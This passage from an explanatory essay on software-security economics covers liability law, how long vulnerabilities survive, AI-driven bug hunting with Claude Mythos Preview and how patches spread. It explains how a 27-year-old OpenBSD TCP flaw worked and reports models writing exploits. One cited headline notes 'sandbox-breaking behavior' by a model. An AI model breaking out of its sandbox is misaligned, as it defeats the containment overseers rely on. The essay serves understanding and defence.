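If makers avoid the cost of their flaws, the law could make them pay it. In Varian's model, the right rule depends on how different people's efforts combine to produce security. Where security depends on everyone's total effort, whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. For a missing length check, that is surely the maker. Where security depends on whoever makes the least effort, fully compensating victims would leave them no reason to install patches. Varian therefore favours a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay.

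The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed something similar. Software makers could no longer have used contracts to escape all liability, but those that followed good development practices would have had some legal protection. Congress had passed no such law when the administration left office in January 2025. As part of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's Secure by Design campaign, 68 companies signed a pledge in May 2024 to work towards seven goals within a year, such as using fewer default passwords and removing whole classes of vulnerability. The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty, so it could benefit companies that wanted to show they took care over security, but it did little about losses to third parties.

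The European Union has chosen to hold software makers liable by law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not a business's purely financial losses.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, regulates the products themselves. The Commission argued for it partly because buyers struggle to tell which products are secure (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).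 Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours and an initial assessment within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

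The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act's implementation is behind schedule. The Commission had planned the first technical standards for the third quarter of 2026, but the first one came out on 18 November, with over 30 more in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Some developers also think the Act's requirements are excessive. Tsai quotes one who complains that the five years of updates restart with each copy sold.

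Most makers will assess their own products, but higher-risk products such as firewalls will need an independent check. Self-assessment allows even more leniency than letting makers choose their own laboratory did, although the fines should discourage the worst abuses. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will also be easier to meet for a maker that has barely looked for flaws than for one that has searched hard. Much will depend on how strictly national authorities enforce the Act's broader duty to build security in from the design stage.

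## How many flaws deployed software contains, and how long they last

The number of flaws a study finds depends partly on how hard people looked. The seL4 kernel is an extreme example. In *Formal Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2023) reports that shallow testing revealed 16 bugs in the kernel and work on the formal proof revealed 460. Of those 460, 160 were in the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code and the rest were in its design and specification. The C code therefore had about 18 bugs per thousand lines, but a maker who relied on the testing would have known of fewer than two per thousand.

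Defect density is the number of defects per thousand lines of code. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate of three to six for well-written code, which would mean 3,000 to 6,000 defects in a program of a million lines. Many of those would only annoy users, and the density doesn't show how many would help an attacker.

### Simple mistakes in Linux

An automatic checker applies the same tests to every line of code. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) ran 12 checkers on 21 versions of the kernel of Linux, a free operating system. Each checker looked for violations of one simple rule, such as never using memory after releasing it. The checkers found 1,025 bugs, not all of which were inspected by hand. Error rates in device drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware, were up to three to seven times those in the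 rest of the kernel.

The Linux bugs lasted an average of 1.8 years. This figure is probably too low, because the researchers had reported several hundred errors to the developers, who then fixed an unusually large number at once. Adjusting for this raises the average to 2.5 years.

Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, repeated the study on versions from 2003 to 2011. They could not get the original checkers, so they wrote their own and first tried them on the last kernel in the older study. They found 569 faults in its roughly 2.1 million lines, or 0.27 per thousand lines. Over the next decade the kernel more than doubled in size, but the number of faults per line fell, and drivers were no longer the worst part. Developers kept adding faults of the same kinds and removed them only slightly faster than they added them. The average fault still lasted between 2.5 and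 3 years, though the kinds most likely to crash a machine in normal use lasted as little as one year.

Heiser calls this rate of improvement disappointing for bugs that a tool can find automatically. The rate suggests that making flaws easier to find won't remove them quickly unless somebody has the time and a reason to fix them.

Not all of these faults are vulnerabilities, but at least one fault of a kind Palix and colleagues counted had let an attacker take full control of a machine. Low counts on such simple tests are also weak evidence of overall security. When Chou and colleagues ran four of their checkers on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, its error rates were 1.2 to 6 times those of Linux.

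### Reported vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and Firefox

Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD's vulnerabilities instead. They collected 140 reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched old versions of the source code to find when each one first appeared. Of the 140, 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied. This is about what one would expect, since 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.

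Finding half of those 87 old flaws took at least 2.6 years. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. According to a statistical model that fitted this trend, people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws after seven and a half years.

This decline was evidence against Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, whose data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in any given program over long periods. Ozment and Schechter had better records of when each flaw first appeared, but they studied a system whose developers work unusually hard on security. They also had no data on how much effort people put into searching, so the decline might partly mean that fewer people were looking at old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of vulnerability fixes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox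 browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

OpenBSD had about 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of code. Some engineers expect three to six defects per thousand lines. At that rate, only one in every 450 to 900 of OpenBSD's defects would have been reported as a vulnerability. Nobody knows how many of the others an attacker could have exploited.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The density of known flaws fell over time in both programs, but newly written code did not become reliably safer.

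| | OpenBSD | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Median life of a vulnerability | 477 days | 308 days |
| One in ten lasted longer than | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Average density of flaws not yet fixed, per million lines | 3.9 | 45.9 |

The OpenBSD median is about half the earlier figure, partly because the two studies date flaws differently. When it was unclear which version had introduced a flaw, Ozment and Schechter used the earliest possible date, while Shi and colleagues used the latest for their main figures. Both studies also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, which will last longer than they have so far. According to daily.dev's *A twenty five years old curl bug*, one flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, lasted nearly 25 years, and the median age of curl's security flaws when fixed is over seven years.

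CVE entries are an even rougher measure. More than half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 136 of the 263, had no CVE identifier, while a single identifier sometimes covered several Firefox flaws. The entries also range from trivial to disastrous, and experts can disagree about how serious a flaw is. The curl project rated its 25-year-old flaw low severity, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA at first scored it 9.1 out of 10. A jump in the number of CVEs, such as the one in 2026, may reflect better searching rather than worse code.

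### How long a secret flaw stays secret

All the flaws in those studies eventually became public. Intelligence agencies and exploit sellers keep other flaws secret, and outsiders rarely see their records. RAND obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of which used flaws still unknown to the public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that an exploit and its flaw last 6.9 years on average before the flaw becomes public. About a quarter last less than 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Exploit developers typically needed 22 days to write an exploit once they had found a usable flaw.

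The lifetimes in the RAND data may be unusually long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that an executive at Exodus, a company that sells exploits, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. That estimate comes from experience rather than a published dataset, but the RAND data come from a small collection that may not be typical either.

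Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. CyberScoop reported that the figure is below 1% for the first 90 days and reaches 40% over the full 14 years. The 5.7% looks too low beside the estimated lifetimes, since losing a quarter of exploits in 18 months is about 17% a year. This may be because a stockpile consists largely of flaws that have already survived for some time, which are probably the hardest to find.

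Other researchers have found higher rates. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them serious, and found that 12.7% overall had been reported by at least two independent finders.

| Flaws studied | Share that others also found | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private exploits | 5.7% in a year | Someone else made the flaw public |
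| Microsoft products, 2002–04 | just under 8% | Microsoft credited more than one finder |
| Chrome, 1,798 flaws | 10.8% | A second party reported the flaw before it became public |
| Firefox | 14% | The same |
| Android, 352 flaws | 21.9% | The same |
| OpenSSL, 57 flaws | about 3.5% | OpenSSL credited more than one finder |

The gap in speed is larger than one would expect from the percentages. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports of the same flaw came within a month of the first, but hardly any of RAND's flaws became public within three months.

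Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaw in each sample. Many people search Chrome with similar tools, often hoping for a reward from Google, so two of them are more likely to find the same flaw, as happened with Heartbleed. A group that wants its exploits to last has good reason to look where others don't. The two studies also measured different events. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry mainly that a foreign intelligence service will find the same flaw and keep it secret, and that RAND's data show only when flaws became public. Herr and colleagues could not observe secret discoveries either, and they stopped counting once a flaw was public because people then have little reason to report it again.

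The rates also depend on how researchers count. The first version of *Taking Stock* included duplicates that Google's testing system had generated automatically. The researchers corrected the Chrome rate to between 6% and 9% in Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get*, and their revised paper gives 10.8% after a manual check of the records.

All these rates are well above zero, so fixing flaws takes some away from attackers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) concludes that such fixing has made flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, harder for attackers to find. But if RAND's collection is at all typical, a maker that pays outsiders for reports will mostly remove the flaws that many people can find, and the flaws a top-tier attacker keeps secret will last much longer.

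### What happened when Android stopped adding one kind of flaw

When one program has fewer known flaws than another, it is hard to tell whether its code is better or people have searched it less. Android, Google's phone operating system, is closer to a natural experiment, because its developers changed the programming language used for most new code and left most of the old code alone.

They did this because failures of memory safety, such as the document server's missing length check, made up most of the serious flaws in large C and C++ programs. Microsoft's Matt Miller reported in 2019 that they accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year, a share that had barely changed in over a decade. Google's Chrome team found about the same share in 2020 among 912 serious bugs. In Android the share was 76% in 2019. But *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small informal analysis,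 found that the share in OpenBSD was less than half that at Microsoft and Mozilla.

Android's developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages, particularly Rust. According to Google's security team, memory-safety flaws fell to 35% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2022, 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 and a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. These figures imply that Android's total number of vulnerabilities roughly halved between 2019 and 2024, even though flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to about 110.

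Changing only new code can greatly reduce the number of flaws, even when millions of old lines remain, because people keep finding and fixing old flaws. The total stays high only if new code keeps adding more. Suppose a program has 1,000 memory-safety flaws, and its developers fix a quarter of them each year, which is roughly what the median life of 2.6 years in OpenBSD would imply. If new code adds 250 flaws a year, the total never changes. If all new code is memory-safe, the total falls to 750 after one year and about 240 after five, even though nobody has rewritten the old code. If only half of the new code is memory-safe, the total settles at 500.

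The example assumes that the remaining flaws don't get harder to find, but the mainframe data and RAND's long-lived exploits both cast doubt on this. The last few flaws may survive for decades. Still, Google estimated in 2024 that new code has 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code, and the example's fixed rate of a quarter a year gives a ratio of 4.2, within that range. Because older code tends to have fewer flaws, rewriting it is often a worse use of effort than changing how people write new code.

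By November 2025, Android contained about five million lines of Rust. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the highest statistically plausible rate, about 1.1 per million, would be about 900 times lower than the rate for the C and C++ code.

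Some of that gap may exist because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it. Google also improved its testing and added other defences over the same period. These factors seem unlikely to explain a difference this large, particularly since new code usually has more flaws per line. The figure of 1,000 is harder to compare with other projects. It is about 150 times the density of all reported vulnerabilities in the original OpenBSD study, which probably reflects how each group searched and counted as much as the quality of the code.

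### One flaw in thousands of programs

Memory-safe languages would not have prevented Log4Shell, one of the most serious vulnerabilities of recent years, because the flaw was in Log4j, which is written in Java, a memory-safe language. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a record of what they do. From 2013 it had a feature that looked for instructions in the text it recorded. If the text contained a particular kind of web address, Log4j would contact that address and could run code from it.

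Suppose the document server uses Log4j to record every name typed into its login page. An attacker can instead type an address that points to their own program, and the server will fetch and run that program. The server doesn't have to be on the internet if it records text that another machine passes on. Log4j worked as its developers had designed it, so a proof that its code matched the design might not have prevented the attack.

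A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, and it became public the following month, about eight years after it first appeared. Google's Open Source Insights team then found that more than 17,000 packages, or about 4% of Maven Central, the main public collection of Java software, depended on the vulnerable part of Log4j. In the team's first, broader count, most affected packages used Log4j only indirectly, through a chain of other packages that was often five steps long.

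In a chain like that, the developer at the top may not know that the program uses Log4j, and may have to wait for several other developers to update their packages, one after another. Even a firm whose own code is perfect inherits the flaws of every package that code depends on. A study that counts vulnerabilities would count Log4Shell once, although each organisation had to find and repair every affected program it ran. One US cabinet department told the government's Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

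## What mass searches by machines have found

Machines now do much of the searching for flaws. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which began in 2016, continuously runs fuzzers on free software that many other programs depend on. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects, by Google's count. But a fuzzer usually detects a flaw only when it causes an obvious failure, such as a crash, so it rarely detects that a program has given access to the wrong user.

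DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether language models could do better. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in the code. Together, the systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted.

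In most searches, nobody can tell how many flaws were missed, but here the organisers had planted flaws and knew that the systems missed 23% of them. If the systems were equally good at finding real flaws, the code had about 23, of which about five remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because the real flaws, unlike the planted ones, had already gone undetected through years of testing.

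### The search with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it was skilled at attacking software, but gave access to selected software makers and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic's own researchers found with the model in about a month.

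For each attempt, the researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, then asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out possible flaws and ran the program to check them. It then either reported no flaw or wrote a report with a demonstration of the one it had found. Hundreds of copies might all find the same flaw, so the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. Another copy then filtered out reports that were false or trivial.

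The researchers concentrated on memory-safety errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. They had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

A test on Firefox also showed that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for those flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment and got part of the way in another 29. All the attempts targeted the same set of flaws, so the 181 successes do not show how many flaws Firefox contained. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a web page's code even after an attacker has taken control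 of it, so a real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw.

A broader test used about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz's collection. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where input can enter a program. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from one, the mildest, to five, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and another older model each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at grade one, about 100 at grade two and one at grade three. Mythos Preview produced 595 at grades one and two combined, and a handful at grades three and four. It reached grade five in ten fully patched programs.

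Only ten of the 7,000 attempts, or one in 700, found anything that serious. But OSS-Fuzz already covered these programs, and one attempt at each entry point is hardly an exhaustive search.

One of the model's discoveries closely resembles the document server's missing length check. The network file-sharing code in the FreeBSD operating system copied data from a login message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but its length check allowed up to 400. The flaw was 17 years old. After a single request from the researchers, Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of the server without a password.

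Two common defences that would normally have made this attack harder were missing. Compilers can place a guard value next to a block of memory to detect an overflow, but FreeBSD's settings added one only to blocks declared as text, and the programmer had declared this one as numbers. FreeBSD also does not randomise the layout of its kernel's memory. Carlini and colleagues say someone reading the source code might have assumed the guard was there and dismissed the flaw as harmless. They also suggest people skip some important files because "obviously someone would have checked that before", whereas a model can search nearly all of them.

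Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. But when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

### How serious the findings were

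Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and outsiders could check few of the details at the time. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the researchers withheld details of the rest. They published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld reports. These will later prove that the reports existed in April, but not that they were correct.

Professional testers reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and were within one level in 98%. The software's maintainers have given lower ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at published findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

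The two samples differ, which may explain part of the gap. Maintainers also know how people use their software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, though they may play down their own mistakes. Even the maintainers considered about half of these findings serious, but it would be unwise to take the model's ratings of thousands of unreviewed findings at face value.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

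The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the set of rules that computers use for most internet traffic. TCP numbers every byte so that the receiver can confirm which ones have arrived.

Suppose a computer running OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which now has one entry, 11 to 14. When another confirmation arrives, OpenBSD deletes any gap the confirmation fills. If the confirmation also reveals a new gap beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, OpenBSD adds it to the end of the list.

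This code contained two mistakes. First, it checked whether the end of a confirmed range was plausible, but not the start. This is usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10. Second, if a confirmation deleted the only gap and then added a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted, which crashes the machine. The second mistake seems impossible to trigger, because the confirmed range would have to start at or below 11 to delete the gap and above 20 to add another.

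But TCP numbers have only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by going the shorter way round. On a 12-hour clock, 8 o'clock is five hours before 1 and five hours after 3, so by this method it comes both before 1 and after 3. An attacker can likewise choose a start about halfway round the TCP range, which OpenBSD will treat as both below 11 and above 20. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap, tries to add another and crashes.

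The flaw let anyone who could reach an OpenBSD machine over TCP crash it repeatedly, but not take control of it. OpenBSD often runs firewalls and routers, so a crash could cut off a whole network.

OpenBSD added this feature in 1998, and nobody noticed the flaw, probably for several reasons. Each mistake looks harmless on its own, and the dangerous step seems unreachable to anyone who thinks of TCP numbers as ordinary numbers. Genuine traffic never triggers the flaw, because the numbers in a real connection are always close together. Random testing would rarely trigger it. If the start of the gap and the highest confirmed byte are 10,000 bytes apart, a randomly chosen start will satisfy both conditions about once in 430,000 tries. The tester must also open a connection, create exactly one gap and get the rest of the message right.

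The earlier counts of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities therefore left this one out.

### What the search cost

The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, or about $20 per run. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but spending $50 would not reliably find such a flaw, because the researchers could not know beforehand which run would succeed.

If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, a buyer who keeps paying for runs until one succeeds will spend $20,000 on average. A 90% chance of success takes about 2,300 runs, or $46,000. These figures are rough, because if exactly one of the thousand runs found the flaw, the true chance per run could plausibly be anywhere from one in 180 to one in 40,000. The average cost would then be anywhere from $3,600 to $800,000.

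But the $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, although this was the most serious. If there were 40, each cost about $500 on average. These figures exclude the researchers' time and the time OpenBSD's developers needed to check the reports and repair the code. An attacker has nothing to repair and can avoid most of that work.

Carlini and colleagues report a similar cost of about $10,000 for several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The best-known flaw from that search was 16 years old, and they thought it would be hard to exploit. So $20,000 is not a typical price for taking over a well-built system, but a medium-sized company or a criminal gang could easily afford to spend that much on a search that once required a team of specialists.

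### A year with 100,000 CVE entries

Many other people were searching with AI by then, and the public catalogue grew rapidly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI.

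Little of this comes directly from any one programme. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total. This count understates what Glasswing has achieved, because only Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects are visible from outside. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public records omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) found that a group of notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly three and a half times their monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that the new models were responsible, though it doesn't show which model found which flaws.

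The growth also has causes other than AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks disclosed flaws, entries have increased partly because the CVE Program now lets more organisations issue identifiers. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a few makers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined whether AI finds different kinds of flaws than people do. The table shows its results for January to August, as reported by Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The risk ratings are Google's own.

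| | Probably found with AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Let an attacker run their own code from a distance | 50% | 26% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |

About 3% of the flaws in each group are rated above medium risk, so the main difference is that AI searches found a larger share of medium-risk flaws and a smaller share of low-risk ones. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning software at random. A person who looked only at those systems might also find fewer trivial flaws. Public records often omit AI's role in finding a flaw, so the group not credited to AI must include some AI discoveries.

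### Whether flaws are running out

If serious flaws are sparse, as Dan Geer believed, so much searching should eventually find them all, at least in the most closely examined programs. The evidence so far is mixed.

The best evidence that models can run out of flaws to find comes from curl, which is far smaller than a browser or an operating system. Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that leaves more of the checking to a project's own developers. By early November the curl team had rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, with nine still to assess. These results are some evidence that today's models have already found most of the serious flaws they can find in curl. The many false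 alarms are weaker evidence, because they may show only that the scanner is often wrong.

The evidence from Firefox suggests the opposite. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, some up to 20 years old, after Opus 4.6 had already produced 112 genuine bug reports. People found an average of about 163 vulnerabilities a year in Firefox between 2011 and 2020. The two AI searches probably involved different amounts of effort, but the first clearly left many flaws for the second to find. If discoveries fell steadily over several later releases under equally intense searching, that would suggest the flaws were running out.

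Linux shows early signs of improvement. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, passed on news about BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. Its developers were fixing bugs faster than new reports came in. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes him as saying this was a sign that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn", though he thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

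A shrinking backlog is good news, but it does not show that flaws are becoming scarce. If developers receive 60 reports a month and fix 70, the backlog shrinks even if new flaws are found at the same rate as before. Torvalds also credited AI with much of the fixing, so the change in BPF may be due to faster repairs.

The catalogue as a whole shows no peak. Zero Day Clock had 57,883 entries for the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. By mid-November, CVE.ICU's total was almost 40,000 higher, an increase of about 16,000 a month over two and a half months. The two sites may count slightly differently, but that could hardly explain a doubling. As late as September, experts had projected 96,000 entries for the whole year. But the catalogue covers all kinds of software, including much that nobody had searched carefully before, so the number of new entries could keep rising even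 while a few well-searched programs run out of flaws.

### Telling exhaustion from a pause

If reports of flaws in a program fall sharply next year, the program might have few flaws left. The people searching it might also have moved on, run out of money or fallen behind with checking, or they might have found everything that current models can find. In that last case, the reports will increase again when a better model arrives.

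Two teams can estimate how many flaws a program contains by searching the same version independently and comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If the first team finds 200 flaws, the second finds 150 and 60 are in both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. The teams have found 290 between them, so about 210 remain. If 120 were in both lists, the estimated total would be 250 and only 20 would remain.

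This kind of overlap may be increasing. VulnCheck reports that between early September and early November, the number of findings Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600, out of nearly 38,000. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. But Anthropic updates its records in occasional large batches, so part of the rise may be due to late recording.

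The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the program contained another 1,000 flaws that neither team's tools could detect, the two lists and the estimate would be the same. Language models trained on similar material may well miss the same flaws. A large overlap between their lists would then show that they had found nearly all the flaws such models can find, which may be only a small part of the total.

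A better test would use a different model to search the same program. The program's maker would run one model repeatedly on the same version until it found almost nothing new, repair everything, and then run a much stronger model with the same budget. If the stronger model also found almost nothing, that would be good evidence that few flaws remained. Dozens of serious new finds would mean that the first model had missed them. Planting some realistic flaws first, as DARPA did, would show whether either model was searching well. Recording the age of each flaw would also help, because once the old flaws are gone, nearly all new discoveries should be in recent code. Mythos Preview was still finding flaws from the 1990s.

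The mainframe data suggest that each new batch of flaws may take ten times as much searching as the last, so a pause in discoveries could look very much like a sign that the flaws have run out. A model that searches ten times as efficiently could then find the next batch with about the same effort as the last.

Models have continued to improve since April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further improvement in November. Some of these tests reuse old targets such as Firefox 147, so they measure the model's skill but not how many flaws remain in current software.

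On 27 October, more than six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had developed over the previous few months. This is the closest thing so far to a test with a stronger model. Two of the attacks, against the Chrome and Safari browsers, needed only one click from the victim. Another ran the attacker's code remotely on Linux without any action by the victim. Mythos Preview had failed to do this against the Linux kernel in April after several thousand scans.

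## How quickly known flaws are repaired and exploited

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's developers have repaired it and its users have installed the patch.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running counts of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The counts show where flaws are delayed on the way to being fixed. These were the figures on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What has to happen |
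|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | A Claude model reports a possible flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm decides the flaw is real, grades its severity and writes a report |
| Reported | 5,087 | The finding goes to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | A maintainer replies |
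| Patched upstream | 629 | The maintainers write and release a fix |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings went through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, partly because some of them ask for unchecked findings. Human review is the slowest step in Anthropic's process, so a project with its own security staff may prefer to check the findings itself. However, maintainers then have to weed out the false alarms.

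The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises those that look most serious. The 94.2% also includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Anthropic's backlog of unreported candidate vulnerabilities grew from about 21,400 in June to about 32,900 in November. In June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidates, and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that clearing the rest at that pace would take about 2.4 years. By November, Anthropic had sent another 3,491 reports, but its models had produced 14,947 more candidates. Many of the unreported candidates may turn out to be false or trivial, but someone has to check them to find out which.

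Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share will probably rise, since many of the reports were recent and patches take time. Garrity also found several patches released before Anthropic reported the flaw, so the maintainers must have learned of it some other way.

### From a released patch to an installed one

"Upstream" means the original project, as opposed to the products and machines that use its code. Suppose the document server uses a free library to open compressed files, and the library's maintainers fix a flaw. The server's maker has to put the new library into its program, test it and release an update. If another company sells the server preinstalled on a small box, that company has to issue its own update. Then each office has to install it. If the maintainers, the server's maker, the box's seller and the office each act promptly 80% of the time,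 the fix is installed without a delay only 41% of the time.

Some owners never learn that they need the update. Anthropic notes that maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory, so an organisation that relies on the public catalogue of known flaws may see no reason to hurry.

Verizon's 2024 breach report found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to repair half of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. About 8% were still open after a year. The government had warned about these flaws, so others probably take longer to repair.

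Organisations delay installing updates partly out of caution. An administrator has to find every affected machine, check that the update won't break anything the business depends on, and choose a time to restart. The number of patches makes this harder. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July 2026.

### Why a patch helps attackers

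Anyone who compares the document server before and after its patch can see the new length check. They learn from it that the old version accepted names that were too long, and roughly where in the program this happened, so they don't have to search the whole program for a flaw. They may still have to work out how to exploit it.

Keeping the source code secret makes this harder but does not prevent it, because specialists can compare the machine instructions in the two versions. A maker can mix the repair with unrelated changes or delay publishing an explanation, but attackers can still get the repaired program and study it once customers have it.

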